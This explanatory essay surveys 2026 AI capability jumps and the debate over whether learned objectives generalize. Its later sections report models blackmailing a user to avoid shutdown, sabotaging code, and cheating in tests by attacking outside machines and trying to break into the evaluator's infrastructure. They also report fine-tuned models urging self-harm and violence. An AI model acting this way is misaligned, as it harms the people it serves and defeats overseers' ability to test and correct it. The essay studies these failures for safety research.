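This is the best candidate so far for a general capability jump. It appeared in models from several companies and across many tests, and R1 gained about a year's worth of progress without a new base model. Still, an index made mostly of checkable problems can't show how far the gain spread beyond them. The first reasoning models' uneven results in biology, writing and software engineering suggest it spread much less there.

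### Claude Mythos Preview and the writing of exploits

In April 2026 Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to a group of companies so that they could secure their software before such a model became widely available. Anthropic described the model as a leap in finding vulnerabilities, which are flaws in a program that an attacker could use, and in developing exploits, which turn a known flaw into a working attack.

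Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks, most of them tests of exploit development, into a single index. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the straight-line trend since early 2025 (90% interval, 3 to 13 months). OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released the same month, was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months). Some observers had seen no difference between the two, partly because they were looking at an earlier version of Mythos Preview that was about as good as GPT-5.5, and partly because both models were close to the maximum score on several of the older tests.

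All-or-nothing scoring can make steady progress look like a jump, but it can't account for all of Mythos Preview's gain. One of the tests behind the result, ExploitGym, gives a model credit only if it runs code of its own choosing on the target. However, Mythos Preview also improved sharply on two tests that give partial credit. ExploitBench awards up to 16 points for each of 41 flaws in a browser's JavaScript engine, depending on how much control the model gains. On the UK AI Security Institute's simulated networks, the score is the number of attack steps a model completes.

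Anthropic released Mythos 5 two months after Mythos Preview, and it was only modestly better on cybersecurity tests. If Mythos Preview had marked the start of a much steeper trend, Mythos 5 should have risen further above the old one. The results look more like a jump followed by ordinary progress, though two related models are weak evidence for either interpretation.

It is much less clear that the model's ability to find flaws jumped. Among 21 large organizations, the number of serious vulnerabilities recorded was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had supplied up to $100 million in credits for the search, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws on that budget. In curl, a heavily checked code library that other AI scanners had already examined, Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI concludes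 that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws and that the new model's advantage lay mostly in raising fewer false alarms and judging which flaws were serious. Being better at writing exploits helps with both, since a working attack proves that a flaw is real.

General capability progressed steadily in the spring of 2026, even as capability in one part of cybersecurity jumped. The best score on Epoch AI's general index rose from 155.1 in December 2025 to 162.5 in June 2026. That is a rate of 15 points a year, almost the same as the 14 that reasoning models had averaged since 2024. Todd reports an outside estimate, converted from Anthropic's own scores, that put Mythos Preview on trend for the index.

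Todd considers four explanations for the model's lead on coding and agent tasks. First, the lead could be an outlier or Anthropic catching up. Second, Anthropic could have done an unusually large training run, since the model cost users about five times as much as its predecessor and may have been about five times as large. Third, models might be learning general skills in planning and error correction. Fourth, AI tools might have made Anthropic's researchers much faster. Todd finds the first two most plausible.

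If a larger training run produced this jump, it would be a case of abilities emerging with scale. Capability overhang may also have contributed. An attacker often has to link several minor flaws into one serious attack, and Cloudflare and Palo Alto Networks both reported that Mythos Preview could do this. A model that already understood each flaw separately would gain a lot from becoming reliable enough to link them. The public test scores fit both explanations and don't show how much each contributed.

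### Anthropic's faster trend

By autumn there was also evidence for Todd's fourth explanation. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR worked inside Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, with access to staff, unreleased models' scores, and data on training and computing power. This work resulted in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, which covers Anthropic's own version of the capabilities index. Most tests in that version have a clear goal and a checkable result.

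Anthropic's models gained about 15 points a year on this index before October 2025 and about 29 afterwards, according to the Chinese news site Ifeng's (2026) report on the assessment's graph. That is 1.9 times as fast (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The result also depends on how the difficulty of the questions is estimated, and under other assumptions METR got ratios from 1.1, which is hardly any acceleration, to 2.9. METR judged overall that progress was about twice as fast as before, but would not have been surprised if the true ratio were near 1.3 or 3.

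The assessment also shows how later models can settle whether a change was a jump. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone who looked only at Anthropic's public models could have described their progress as one step at Mythos with no change in the rate. *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, in The Indian Express, lists three unreleased models whose training finished between July and October. With their scores included, the line is steeper, and a single step no longer explains the scores.

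METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It attributed most of the extra speed in October 2026 to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research, and guessed that AI's share was around 80%. If progress ran at 1.9 times the old rate, AI alone would have raised it to about 1.7 times, since 80% of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7. Other causes probably played a large part when the acceleration began in late 2025.

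This can happen without an abrupt change in any mechanism inside a network, because AI speeds up the people who improve the training. One researcher told METR that some ideas used to take a day or two just to code and get running as an experiment, and that with AI it had become worth trying more of them. Others handed ten ideas at a time to AI agents. Staff estimated in informal polls that the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive, but METR treated these answers as very weak evidence. Even if researchers write code 12 times as fast, they may still wait just as long for an experiment to finish.

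Outsiders can check only part of this. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers. The public graph supports the figure of 1.9, but the 80% depends much more on METR's reading of data that nobody else can see. Infobae adds that the index may exaggerate the improvement in real work because it favors tasks that are easy to check, and that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make later progress look faster by comparison.

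Anthropic's acceleration was a faster trend rather than a jump, and METR measured it on well-specified tasks. For safety, the difference may matter less than it sounds. At 29 points a year, a three-month gap between models brings about 7 points, a gain that used to take Anthropic nearly six months. A developer who runs a full set of safety tests once per model then has twice as much new capability to examine each time, even without a jump. In its companion *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the mid-July models posed little catastrophic risk but thought they had plausibly already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

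### OpenAI's loss thresholds

Test scores measure a finished product, after reinforcement learning and with tools. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) for looking at the base model instead. In November 2026, Pachocki published the log-perplexity (pretraining loss) of OpenAI's base models since GPT-3.5 on text they were not trained on. Lower values mean better prediction.

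Pachocki matches particular values with the abilities that OpenAI saw. If the figures use natural logarithms, each one also corresponds to a typical probability (a geometric average) that the model gives to the correct next token:

| Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token | Abilities |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | 37% | fluent conversation |
| 0.91 (GPT-4) | 40% | useful step-by-step reasoning |
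| below 0.8 | above 45% | major new abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| 0.76 | 47% | a run of groundbreaking results on open mathematics problems |
| 0.68–0.7 | about 50% | further abilities, which Pachocki expects but can't specify |

The small differences in loss compound over a long text. A fall from 0.91 to 0.76 is 0.15 per token, or 15 over 100 tokens. Since e^15 is about 3.3 million, the better model assigns a typical 100-token passage about three million times the probability. The passage is still extremely improbable under both models, at roughly 10^(−33) for the better one and 3 × 10^(−40) for the other. A small change in average loss can therefore accompany large changes in what a model can predict about a text.

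The same fall in loss can also matter more at some points on the scale than at others. The loss can't fall below a certain floor, and nobody knows where that floor is for OpenAI's test data. If it were 0.6, going from 0.91 to 0.76 would remove 48% of the avoidable loss, and going from 0.76 to 0.69 would remove 44% of what was left, although the second drop is less than half as large. If the floor were 0.3, the same two drops would remove 25% and 15%. This is why Pachocki expects smaller improvements to bring larger leaps in ability as models get closer to the floor.

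Pachocki's claim resembles the loss threshold that Du and colleagues found for some exams. Their study compared many models trained on the same data, whereas Pachocki gives one company's history and identifies the thresholds in hindsight. Pachocki says nobody could have predicted which abilities would appear at which loss, and the same uncertainty applies to the range from 0.68 to 0.7.

### Objections to the thresholds

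The test data are a weak point. OpenAI measured the loss on a fixed snapshot of its own code, according to *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* in Hindustan Times. A model trained on more code, or on code in a similar style, would score better without becoming more capable at anything else. Pachocki accepts that predicting code is a poor guide to the general abilities of GPT-2 and GPT-3 because of their training data. In a commentary on Pachocki's essay, Mowshowitz adds that the test set is small. He also notes that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape of the curve is an artifact of the measurement, though Mowshowitz doubts this.

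Changing the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, can also change a model's loss per token without changing how well the model predicts text. Suppose a model's total loss on a file is 900, spread over 1,000 tokens, or 0.90 per token. If a new tokenizer cuts the file into 950 longer tokens and the model predicts the file equally well, the loss per token rises to about 0.95. OpenAI switched to a tokenizer with a larger vocabulary between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and it is unclear whether the published figures correct for this. Taylor and McCoy propose a way to adjust scores for such differences in *The Weighted Perplexity Benchmark*. Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, suggests reporting the loss per byte, which doesn't depend on how a tokenizer divides the text.

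The most serious objection is that the loss of OpenAI's base models barely moved between GPT-4 in March 2023 and GPT-5.2 in December 2025, while scores on Epoch AI's general index rose from 126.2 to 153.3. The tokenizer may have hidden some progress in pretraining, but Mowshowitz draws the more obvious conclusion that nearly all of OpenAI's gains in this period came after pretraining, mainly from reasoning models. Pachocki lists reasoning among the limits of loss as a measure, because learning to reason in text makes a model far more capable without lowering its loss.

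In 2026 the loss began to fall steeply, but the general index did not rise any faster, at least at first. Suleyman reported a loss of 0.819 for a Microsoft base model, well below GPT-4's 0.91, using OpenAI's test data and tokenizer. He placed the model close to the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol. Between GPT-5.2 in December 2025 and GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026, the index rose 7.8 points, or 13 to 14 points a year, the same rate as when the loss was flat. Either reasoning training raises scores on the index's benchmarks much more than better prediction does, or gains from pretraining replaced gains that reasoning training no longer supplied.

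Low loss does not guarantee correct answers either. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) proves that choosing the model with the lowest perplexity can mean choosing a less accurate one. For example, a model that always gives the correct token a probability of 51% would always have the right top choice, with a loss of 0.67. Another model might give the correct token 90% nine times out of ten, but only 5% the tenth time, when it ranks a wrong token first. Its loss would be only 0.39, because its higher confidence on the nine correct tokens outweighs the mistake.

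Finally, ability can rise as loss falls without one causing the other. A company's newer models usually have a lower loss, but they are usually also trained with more computing power, better data and more reinforcement learning. Mowshowitz accepts Pachocki's account of what happened in mathematics but questions how much of it the loss explains. An experiment could help to answer this by giving base models with different losses the same reinforcement learning and then the same open problems, but OpenAI has not published one.

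### The results in mathematics

OpenAI had been giving its models open math problems for more than a year before it switched to the one with a loss of about 0.76, so the jump in mathematics did not come from a new test. After the switch, groundbreaking results arrived one after another, and Pachocki describes watching them appear in a single Slack thread. Because OpenAI moved from one model to the next, we can't tell from its account how the ability grew at the losses in between.

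Two features of mathematics would make steady progress look abrupt. First, a proof needs every step to be right, so, as with exact-match scoring, a small gain in accuracy per step can greatly raise the success rate. Second, mathematics has a backlog of problems that have gone unsolved for decades, and a model that becomes slightly better than the people who tried them can solve a whole group within weeks. Old software has a similar backlog of undiscovered flaws, which may partly explain why recorded vulnerabilities rose so steeply in April and May. In both fields, the number of discoveries could rise sharply after a modest gain in skill and then drop as the easier targets run out.

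The most likely mechanism is a better base model, as in the work on emergence with scale, together with reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. The base model would occasionally produce ideas that work, and reinforcement learning would make it produce them reliably. Both probably improved at the same time, and nothing OpenAI has published separates their effects.

Mathematics and cybersecurity are different enough that simultaneous gains in both suggest something broader than one new skill. But in both fields a computer can often check whether an attempt worked, the same property that made Epoch AI cautious about the rise of reasoning models. A jump in general capability should also appear in work that is hard to check, such as choosing which research question to pursue. Pachocki presents no results on such work for the model at 0.76.

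Pachocki is more worried about a jump in research on pretraining itself. A better base model could find ways to lower the loss further, and the next base model would then be better at finding more. Because every later stage of training builds on the base model, improvements there could spread to many kinds of task at once, whereas a leap in proving theorems might not. Pachocki considers a rapid series of such discoveries conceivable as early as 2027 and wants companies to agree not to go below a certain loss until they can monitor their models better. So far AI deserves only a small part of the credit for the steep fall in loss in 2026, though it has already contributed meaningfully to the design of the newest models. OpenAI attributes the fall mostly to long-term research and investment in computing power. Pretraining research also depends more on experiments than mathematics does, because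 a model can check a proof in minutes but has to train a network to learn whether an idea about training works.

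## The argument over whether objectives follow capabilities

A general capability jump would be much less dangerous if a system's learned objective generalized as reliably as its skills. Test scores can't show whether it would, so much of the debate has been about what training does and doesn't correct.

### The case that skills generalize further

Soares and Yudkowsky, whose list MIRI published, gave overlapping arguments in 2022. Put together, they run as follows:

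1. Reality corrects false beliefs and bad plans in every domain. A false belief leads to wrong predictions, and a bad plan fails.
2. These corrections all push a system toward the same fairly simple core of thinking skills, which also works in domains the system never trained on.
3. Nothing corrects aims in this way. An aim that fits the training examples but differs from the intended one elsewhere need not cause any wrong predictions or failed plans.
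4. So when a system becomes capable far outside its training, its skills will hold up there, but nothing ensures that its aims will.

Soares pictures general capability as a well that many kinds of training can tip a system into. In this picture, falling into the well doesn't determine what the system tries to achieve. Yudkowsky argues that human ratings can't determine this either, because an answer that fools the rater earns the same reward as a good one.

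Soares goes beyond the claim that a system's aims could be wrong and argues that greater skill will damage aims that used to look fine. Accepting shutdown gets in the way of almost any goal, so a more capable system has a reason to work around its habit of doing so. Yudkowsky compares training in such a habit to teaching a system that has mastered arithmetic that 222 + 222 = 555. The system might learn the exception for the sums it practices, but the exception conflicts with the rest of the arithmetic it has learned and would probably fail on new problems.

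*Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well*, written at the interpretability company Goodfire AI in 2026, gives a more concrete version. Suppose faulty data teach a model that logarithms usually start with the digit 2. If the model uses such a logarithm to design a bridge, the result will contradict its other calculations, and it can find the mistake. Suppose instead that data meant to teach kindness also teach the model to like making people dependent on it. The model may notice this desire, but it will judge the desire by its current values, which the same data shaped.

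The essay also argues that careless training harms capabilities less than it harms objectives. Developers who meant to train a model on weather records but loaded Spanish Wikipedia would still get a more knowledgeable model, whereas a careless reward for kindness may teach something else entirely. A model that really cared about people might even score worse than one that didn't, because it would tell raters things they dislike or spend time questioning whether its math exercises help anyone.

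### Human evolution as evidence

Humans are the main example for the view that objectives do not follow capabilities. Soares notes that people with machines far outperform other animals in airspeed, altitude and cargo, although evolution never selected anyone for building rockets. Human desires did not come to track reproductive fitness in the same way. Yudkowsky stresses how late human behavior diverged from fitness. By his dating, farming began about 40,000 years into a 50,000-year rise in capability, and human behavior still served fitness well enough at that point. It stopped doing so only with modern technology such as contraception. If AI followed the same course, a long record of good behavior would be weak evidence about how it would behave later.

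Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, argues that the human jump had a specific cause that AI training lacks. Animals learn throughout their lives, but what they learn dies with them, and only genes carry over. Human culture let each generation keep part of what the last one had learned. Pope estimates that a brain that updates itself twice a second makes more than a billion updates in a 20-year generation, while evolution makes one. If culture preserves just one ten-thousandth of that learning, it advances about 100,000 times as fast as evolution. (This assumes that one brain update is worth at least as much as one step of evolution.)

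AI developers have no comparable waste to eliminate. They put their computing power into one large training run instead of splitting it across millions of tiny ones. They do train each new model from scratch, but each leading model uses far more computing power than the last. If every model used ten times as much as its predecessor, the earlier models combined would have used about 11% as much as the newest. Recovering everything the earlier models had learned would therefore add little.

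Pope also denies that humans are an example of aims that failed to generalize. Evolution shaped how the brain learns, and each person then develops desires while growing up in particular surroundings. On this view, a modern human is a new training run on different data rather than an ancient human placed in a new environment.

Pope accepted that AI progress could become very fast in other ways, such as AI systems doing AI research or gathering their own training data. He expected alignment methods to keep working if AI systems did the research, since they had kept working through advances made by human researchers. He listed eight alignment methods and eleven capability advances, and did not expect any of the 88 pairs to conflict badly. He considered it riskier for AI systems to gather their own training data, because a model's values depend much more on its data than on its architecture.

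### Replies to Pope

Mowshowitz (2023), in *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence*, replied that AI systems working out how to train AI systems look a lot like humans working out how to teach humans. He also argued that the human case must count as some evidence. If civilization had developed gradually over millions of years and people consciously pursued reproductive fitness, everyone would find that reassuring, so the actual history should make us more worried.

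Pope answered in a comment with Bayes' rule. Let G be the hypothesis that some general feature of optimization causes sharp left turns, in AI training as well as in evolution. Then

new odds of G = old odds of G × P(human jump, given G) / P(human jump, given no G)

Pope thinks culture made the human jump almost certain whether or not G is true, so the jump leaves the odds of G almost unchanged. If culture alone gave the jump only a 50% chance, while G made it certain, the jump would double the odds of G. The disagreement therefore depends on how likely the jump was from culture alone.

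Other critics doubt that anyone understands why human capabilities advanced so quickly well enough to rule out an equivalent in AI development. Animals could already pass on some of what they learned, for instance through imitation, so that ability may not explain the human advance. The decisive change may have come when ideas began to compete and spread.

Pope's claim that AI has no gap to close is also more convincing for training than for use. When a conversation ends, a model loses what it learned from its context, much as an animal's learning dies with it. Saved notes preserve only some of that learning, as culture does. Companies run enormous numbers of conversations, so a lot of useful learning may be lost, but nobody has measured how much.

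AI systems that do AI research have since begun to speed up progress. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast in October 2026, which is far below the 100,000-fold acceleration that Pope attributes to culture. That supports his view that this route is less abrupt, at least in its early stages.

### The case that alignment generalizes further

Millidge (2024), in *Alignment Likely Generalizes Further Than Capabilities*, argues the opposite. Developers who train a language model on human feedback often train a separate reward model to predict people's ratings. The reward model may be just a small network, or even a single layer, on top of a large language model. From this, Millidge infers that judging answers is much easier than producing them.

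Other evidence supports the same conclusion. Checking a proof is generally easier than finding one. Young children know what they want, even in unfamiliar situations, long before they are good at getting it. People write about values constantly, so a language model learns about them in pretraining along with everything else. Caution also helps more with values than with skills. A system that is unsure whether an outcome would be good can treat it as bad and avoid it, but caution doesn't help a system build a bridge if it doesn't know how.

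Byrnes argues in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* that people can teach an AI preferences about things that neither they nor the AI can do yet. For example, most people have no idea how to make a super-plague, but they firmly oppose making one.

These are good reasons to expect capable models to understand human values, but weaker reasons to expect them to act on those values. Soares said in 2022 that a model's skill at answering moral questions was little evidence either way, since a system can know what people want without wanting it. A model can also learn to exploit a small reward model, as happened at DeepSeek. Millidge acknowledges this danger and admits not fully understanding how to instill values in an agent that acts partly from trained habit.

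Early experiments have had mixed results on whether values a model learns from text guide its behavior. Anthropic found that training on documents about values changed how a model generalized from later fine-tuning, but OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports that the effect of such documents faded on more realistic tests. Another OpenAI study got better results by rewarding good traits directly, with gains on 44 evaluations that differed from the training.

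### Learning without supervision

Byrnes argues that the two sides have different kinds of system in mind. A group of mathematicians locked in a building for a month with pens and paper will come out knowing more mathematics, because they come up with ideas, reject the bad ones and build on the rest. Byrnes calls a system that can do this on its own an autonomous learner. He thinks Pope explained how ideas spread but left out how people select and accumulate them.

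Byrnes also changes the evolutionary analogy to meet Pope's objections. In his story, a designer called Ev creates humans 100,000 years ago and wants them to reproduce successfully. Ev stands for AI programmers, and a human lifetime stands for a training run. She gives humans a taste for sweet food, an aversion to pain and other sensible drives, checks that they work in prehistoric Africa, and leaves. When she returns, she finds ice cream, video games and birth control. Humans still have the brains and drives she designed, but they have created options she never tested.

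On this account, alignment can generalize well as long as people see each new option and give the system feedback on it. The danger comes when a system keeps discovering options by itself, because its aims then have to work in situations nobody anticipated during training. Developers can supervise their systems much more closely than Ev did, but Byrnes doubts that they will stay involved in every step. He leans toward pessimism but doesn't treat failure as certain.

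One commenter objected that models improve gradually, so developers can test each generation and fix what they find. The commenter added that millions of human stories and legal judgments describe human values in far more detail than Ev's few drives did. Byrnes replied that gradual scaling is irrelevant because a system's capabilities could also grow through its own learning between one model and the next, just as humans went from stone tools to nuclear weapons with essentially the same brains. He expects the move to autonomous learning to take more than a single training run, perhaps a couple of years.

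Pope thinks such learning has a limit. A model can generate many answers, train on the ones a judge scores highest, and repeat, but this works only while the scores track real quality. Scores based on the rules of chess or a proof checker always track quality. In most fields, such as military strategy or engineering design, the scores eventually stop doing so and the model stops improving. Byrnes replies that people developed mathematics without proof checkers by relying on their own judgment of which ideas made sense, and that this judgment improved with practice.

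The jumps of 2026 fit Pope's account better so far, since they came in mathematics and exploit writing, where a computer can check the result. That pattern also weakens Soares and Yudkowsky's first premise. Bad plans may eventually fail in every domain, but training can use only the feedback that arrives in time. A model that plans a ten-year research program gets little more feedback on its plan than on its aims. Its skills in such a field can improve faster than its aims only if they carry over from fields with better feedback, or if the model can judge its own ideas as Byrnes describes.

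### Alien motives and safe behavior

Yudkowsky and Soares renewed their argument in the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Joe Carlsmith, who has since joined Anthropic, answered it in an essay that year. In a talk on the essay, he summarized the book's central argument as three premises: current methods will produce AI systems with a tangle of strange drives that happened to score well in training, the world such a system would most want is worthless to humans, and a superintelligent system could take over and create that world.

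Carlsmith questions the first premise because language models learn concepts such as honesty and helpfulness early in training, so these concepts are available when the models' motives form. Natural selection could not have made early humans care about reproductive fitness directly, because they had no concept of it. The Goodfire essay suggests the reply that having the concept won't help if a different aim earns a higher score. Which effect is stronger probably depends on how closely the reward matches what the developers intended.

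Carlsmith mainly objects to inferring catastrophe from strange motives. He finds it plausible that AI motives will be strange, but says this implies only that a system will behave oddly in some situations. A catastrophe requires the system to seek power when it has a real chance to do so. Image classifiers work in ways that seem alien and make mistakes no human would make, yet they can reliably recognize cats in new photographs. Likewise, a model might learn a concept slightly different from honesty and still be honest whenever it matters.

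This defense works best for an AI that follows instructions and rejects certain actions, which is what Carlsmith wants developers to build. Such a system uses honesty to rule out actions rather than to search for the most honest possible world, so small errors in its concept of honesty do less damage. Carlsmith agrees with Yudkowsky and Soares that small errors could be disastrous in a system that optimizes the whole future for its own values.

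Carlsmith also admits that a filter can fail. If a system pursues a long-term goal and its motives rule out lying, it may find a way to seize power without lying. The filter must also be extremely reliable, since a model with an independent 99.99% chance of rejecting each opportunity to go rogue would still have a 63% chance of taking at least one of 10,000. He hopes that the many well-behaved copies could help contain the few that fail. This depends on failures being independent, but copies with the same weights may fail together. He thinks relying on strange motives in systems smarter than humans might work but is extremely dangerous.

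### Which mechanisms leave aims uncorrected

The mechanisms differ in whether feedback on aims reaches the learning that improves skills:

| Source of improvement | What corrects the skill | Does feedback on aims reach the same learning? |
|---|---|---|
| Learned search | Results during training | Yes, in situations that reveal a wrong target |
| In-context learning and saved notes | Errors and results during use | Not unless someone reviews the work or the notes |
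| Grokking | Pressure toward a more efficient solution | Not through the training score, which is already near its maximum |
| Larger-scale pretraining | The next token of text | Hardly, since most feedback on behavior comes later |
| Reinforcement learning on reasoning | An automatic checker | Yes, but only on what the checker can detect |
| AI systems doing AI research | Experiments | Yes, if people still train and test each new model's behavior |

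In-context learning with saved notes comes closest to the autonomous learning that worries Byrnes. An agent can try something, see it fail, record a better method and use it the next day without anyone rating its behavior. Its weights don't change, but human brains didn't change in the story of Ev either. The comparison is limited because models still make poor use of what they learn from a prompt, and because people can read the notes. Reading them all would become impractical if thousands of agents wrote them continuously.

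The general-core argument fits reinforcement learning on reasoning less well, because this training updates a model's skills and aims together. The argument still applies to behavior the checker misses, and that part of the model's behavior probably grows as tasks become longer and give the model more freedom.

Learned search supports both sides, since a search whose target can be changed will pursue a bad aim as readily as a correctly understood instruction. Pretraining supports Millidge and Carlsmith's side, because it teaches a model what people value before reinforcement learning makes it much more capable. Grokking adds little to either case, because the networks studied had no aims to measure.

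### What would change the odds

If a general core exists, learning in one field should improve performance in many others. The transfer studies of reinforcement learning are some evidence against this, because the gains shrank as tasks became less like the training tasks, though most of the models were small. Large gains in fields a model wasn't trained on would be evidence for a general core.

Experiments could also test whether models correct their own aims. Researchers could give a model a slightly wrong aim and a slightly wrong belief, then let it work for a long time without feedback on its behavior. If Soares and Yudkowsky are right, the model will fix the belief and keep the aim. The claimed difference between skills and aims would look much weaker if models regularly noticed flaws in their aims and asked their developers to correct them. Millidge's thesis would be less plausible if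 models often recognized an action as wrong and took it anyway, especially if they did so more often as they became more capable.

It is harder to say what would refute the prediction that alignment will fail during a jump. Soares wrote in 2022 that most of the advance evidence he expected had already arrived, and that skeptics might stay skeptical until it was too late. He could imagine changing his mind if AI passed certain capability thresholds without a sharp left turn, but he didn't specify the thresholds, so nobody can check whether 2026 models have passed them. Carlsmith objects to a related habit of treating models that behave badly, such as Microsoft's Bing chatbot, as evidence that alignment is hard while learning nothing from models that behave well.

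Good behavior should count as some evidence, but how much depends on whether it comes from the kind of system the argument is about. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* argues that people can still understand what current models are doing by reviewing it directly, so the hardest part of the problem is still to come. The most informative evidence would come from systems that learn on their own for long periods, in tests where researchers can still check the results.

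## Experiments on what happens to learned objectives

Experiments can separate a system's skills from its goals. In some, researchers move a trained system to a new setting, where it still acts competently but pursues the wrong goal. In others, they give a model a little extra training on a narrow subject, and it then misbehaves on many other subjects without gaining any useful ability. The extra training seems to change the model's goal, whereas a system moved to a new setting keeps its old goal, which no longer leads to the intended behavior.

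### The coin at the end of the level

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to play CoinRun, a platform game with computer-generated levels. The agent starts on the left, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns points only by reaching a coin, which is worth 10. In training, the coin was always at the right end of the level, next to a wall. When the researchers moved it to random places, the agent still dodged the obstacles but generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. The reward was correct throughout training, but running to the right end had always earned the same reward as going for the coin.

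Placing the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels made agents pursue it far more reliably in the test, and more randomization improved this further.

In a maze game, the agent needed much more varied training to learn the intended goal. It had to find a piece of cheese that always lay in the upper right corner, and it kept going to that corner after the researchers put the cheese elsewhere. Agents trained with the cheese anywhere in a region around the corner still relied on location unless the region was quite large. The two games may differ in how much reward an agent loses during training by pursuing the wrong aim. An agent that runs right can miss a coin halfway along the level, whereas one that heads for the corner ends up near the cheese anyway.

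Counting how often an agent gets the coin can hide the failure, because an agent that ignores the coin often bumps into it. In *CoinRun* (2023), a baseline agent got the displaced coin 55.50% of the time, and an agent trained in the standard way did only 3.63 percentage points better. The same paper tests ACE, a method that let an agent keep learning in the new levels without reward information from them. The ACE agent went back for a coin in a situation where the standard agent stayed stuck, so correcting a learned objective doesn't always require new rewards.

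The CoinRun agent's exact objective is hard to identify. Its network had an actor, which chose the moves, and a critic, which estimated future reward. The critic gave high values to positions at the end of the level, whether or not a coin was there. When Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable, the agent ran through it in all 114 cases, leaving the position its critic valued most. The actor behaved as if the goal was to go right, while the critic's estimates fitted a goal of reaching the wall. Developers who found one wrong objective in a system could therefore miss another.

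Langosco and colleagues say goal misgeneralization can occur only if training is varied enough to build robust skills and contains a proxy that matches the intended goal in training but not in the new setting. They consider both conditions easy to meet in realistic tasks. The varied training that might produce general capability would meet the first condition almost by definition. It would avoid the second only if it included situations where the proxy and the intended goal call for different actions.

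### Skill that arrives before restraint

In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) added a stricter test, counting a failure as goal misgeneralization only if the system still has the skills to achieve the intended goal in the new setting. The team included all four DeepMind researchers who split the sharp left turn into separate claims.

One of their agents had learned to visit colored spheres in the right order by following an expert. When the researchers replaced the expert with a partner that always took a wrong order, the agent followed it and kept losing points, although it could see its own score. When they instead turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck and did nothing coherent. Getting stuck would usually score about zero, so the agent did worse when it competently followed the wrong partner than when it couldn't act coherently.

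Their Tree Gridworld experiment comes closest to showing an aim fail because of a gain in skill. An agent earns reward by chopping trees, which grow back faster when more of them are standing. The best policy is to hold back when trees are scarce. The agent learns continuously, with no separate test:

1. At first it moves at random and rarely chops a tree, so there are usually 10 trees.
2. Getting better at chopping always increases its reward. Its experience so far fits both chopping sustainably and chopping as fast as possible.
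3. Once it chops well enough, it clears the whole forest in most of the 256 copies of the world in which it runs. Its reward then stays near zero for a long time.
4. It learns to leave the last trees alone, and the forest recovers. Eventually it stops seeking out trees when six or fewer remain.

The agent seemed harmless early on only because it performed its task poorly. As it improved, it created the situation in which its aim failed, much as Soares predicted for more capable systems. Feedback eventually corrected the aim in this case. In other runs, the researchers set the minimum regrowth rate to zero, and the agent drove the trees extinct, after which feedback could no longer help. The experiment still falls well short of a general capability jump, since the agent gained only one skill in a small environment.

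Variety also helped in another game, where agents had to collect apples and could pick up shields against monsters. An agent trained on 25-step episodes, in which monsters were almost always present, kept collecting shields after the monsters were gone. An agent trained on 100-step episodes had experienced the period without monsters, and it behaved almost exactly like one trained on the full 200 steps.

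### Language-model agents

Goal misgeneralization can also occur without a weight update. Shah and colleagues gave DeepMind's Gopher model a prompt with ten example dialogues, in which the model asked for the values of two unknowns before evaluating an expression. Gopher then correctly handled expressions with one or three unknowns, but when given 6 + 2, it asked the user what 6 was. It had learned to ask at least one question before answering, although the prompt included an instruction to give the value once all variables were known.

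Later work on agents has found more serious misconduct, mostly in staged tests. In 2025, researchers reported that models from across the industry would, for example, blackmail a user in an experimental scenario to avoid being shut down. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes four further failures: models sabotaged code, assisted fraud, mislabeled data and coached whistleblowers.

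The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) looked for cheating in its cybersecurity tests, where a model must hack a simulated system, within set rules, to find a hidden string of characters. According to AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, every model it examined sometimes tried to break the rules. Some searched the internet for solutions or attacked machines outside the test. When a configuration error made one test impossible to solve, the model ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's own infrastructure.

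When AISI asked the models about their cheating, the models described it as wrong in less than half of cases. Their written reasoning often didn't mention the cheating, but in some cases a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then took it.

These cases resemble the CoinRun agent because the models skillfully pursued something their users had not asked for. The cases are goal misgeneralization in Shah and colleagues' sense if the companies' training reward was correct and the models still learned the wrong aim. If training sometimes rewarded shortcuts, the models may simply have learned to take them.

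### Narrow training, broad misbehavior

A model's aims can also shift even when it gains no new capability. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on answers that contained insecure code, and the model began to give harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar et al., 2026) reports that the model told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make quick money and called for the eradication of humanity. Researchers have since produced this effect, called emergent misalignment, in many models, with training data that include bad medical advice and risky financial advice.

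Published misalignment rates are hard to compare. Most studies use between a handful and about fifty questions, and another language model judges the answers. Changing the judge or the cutoff can substantially change the rate for the same answers. Fine-tuning can also damage a model's abilities, and incompetent answers may look malicious. Domingues and colleagues therefore count a case as emergent misalignment only if the change comes from fine-tuning, appears outside the subject of the training data and isn't due to lost capability.

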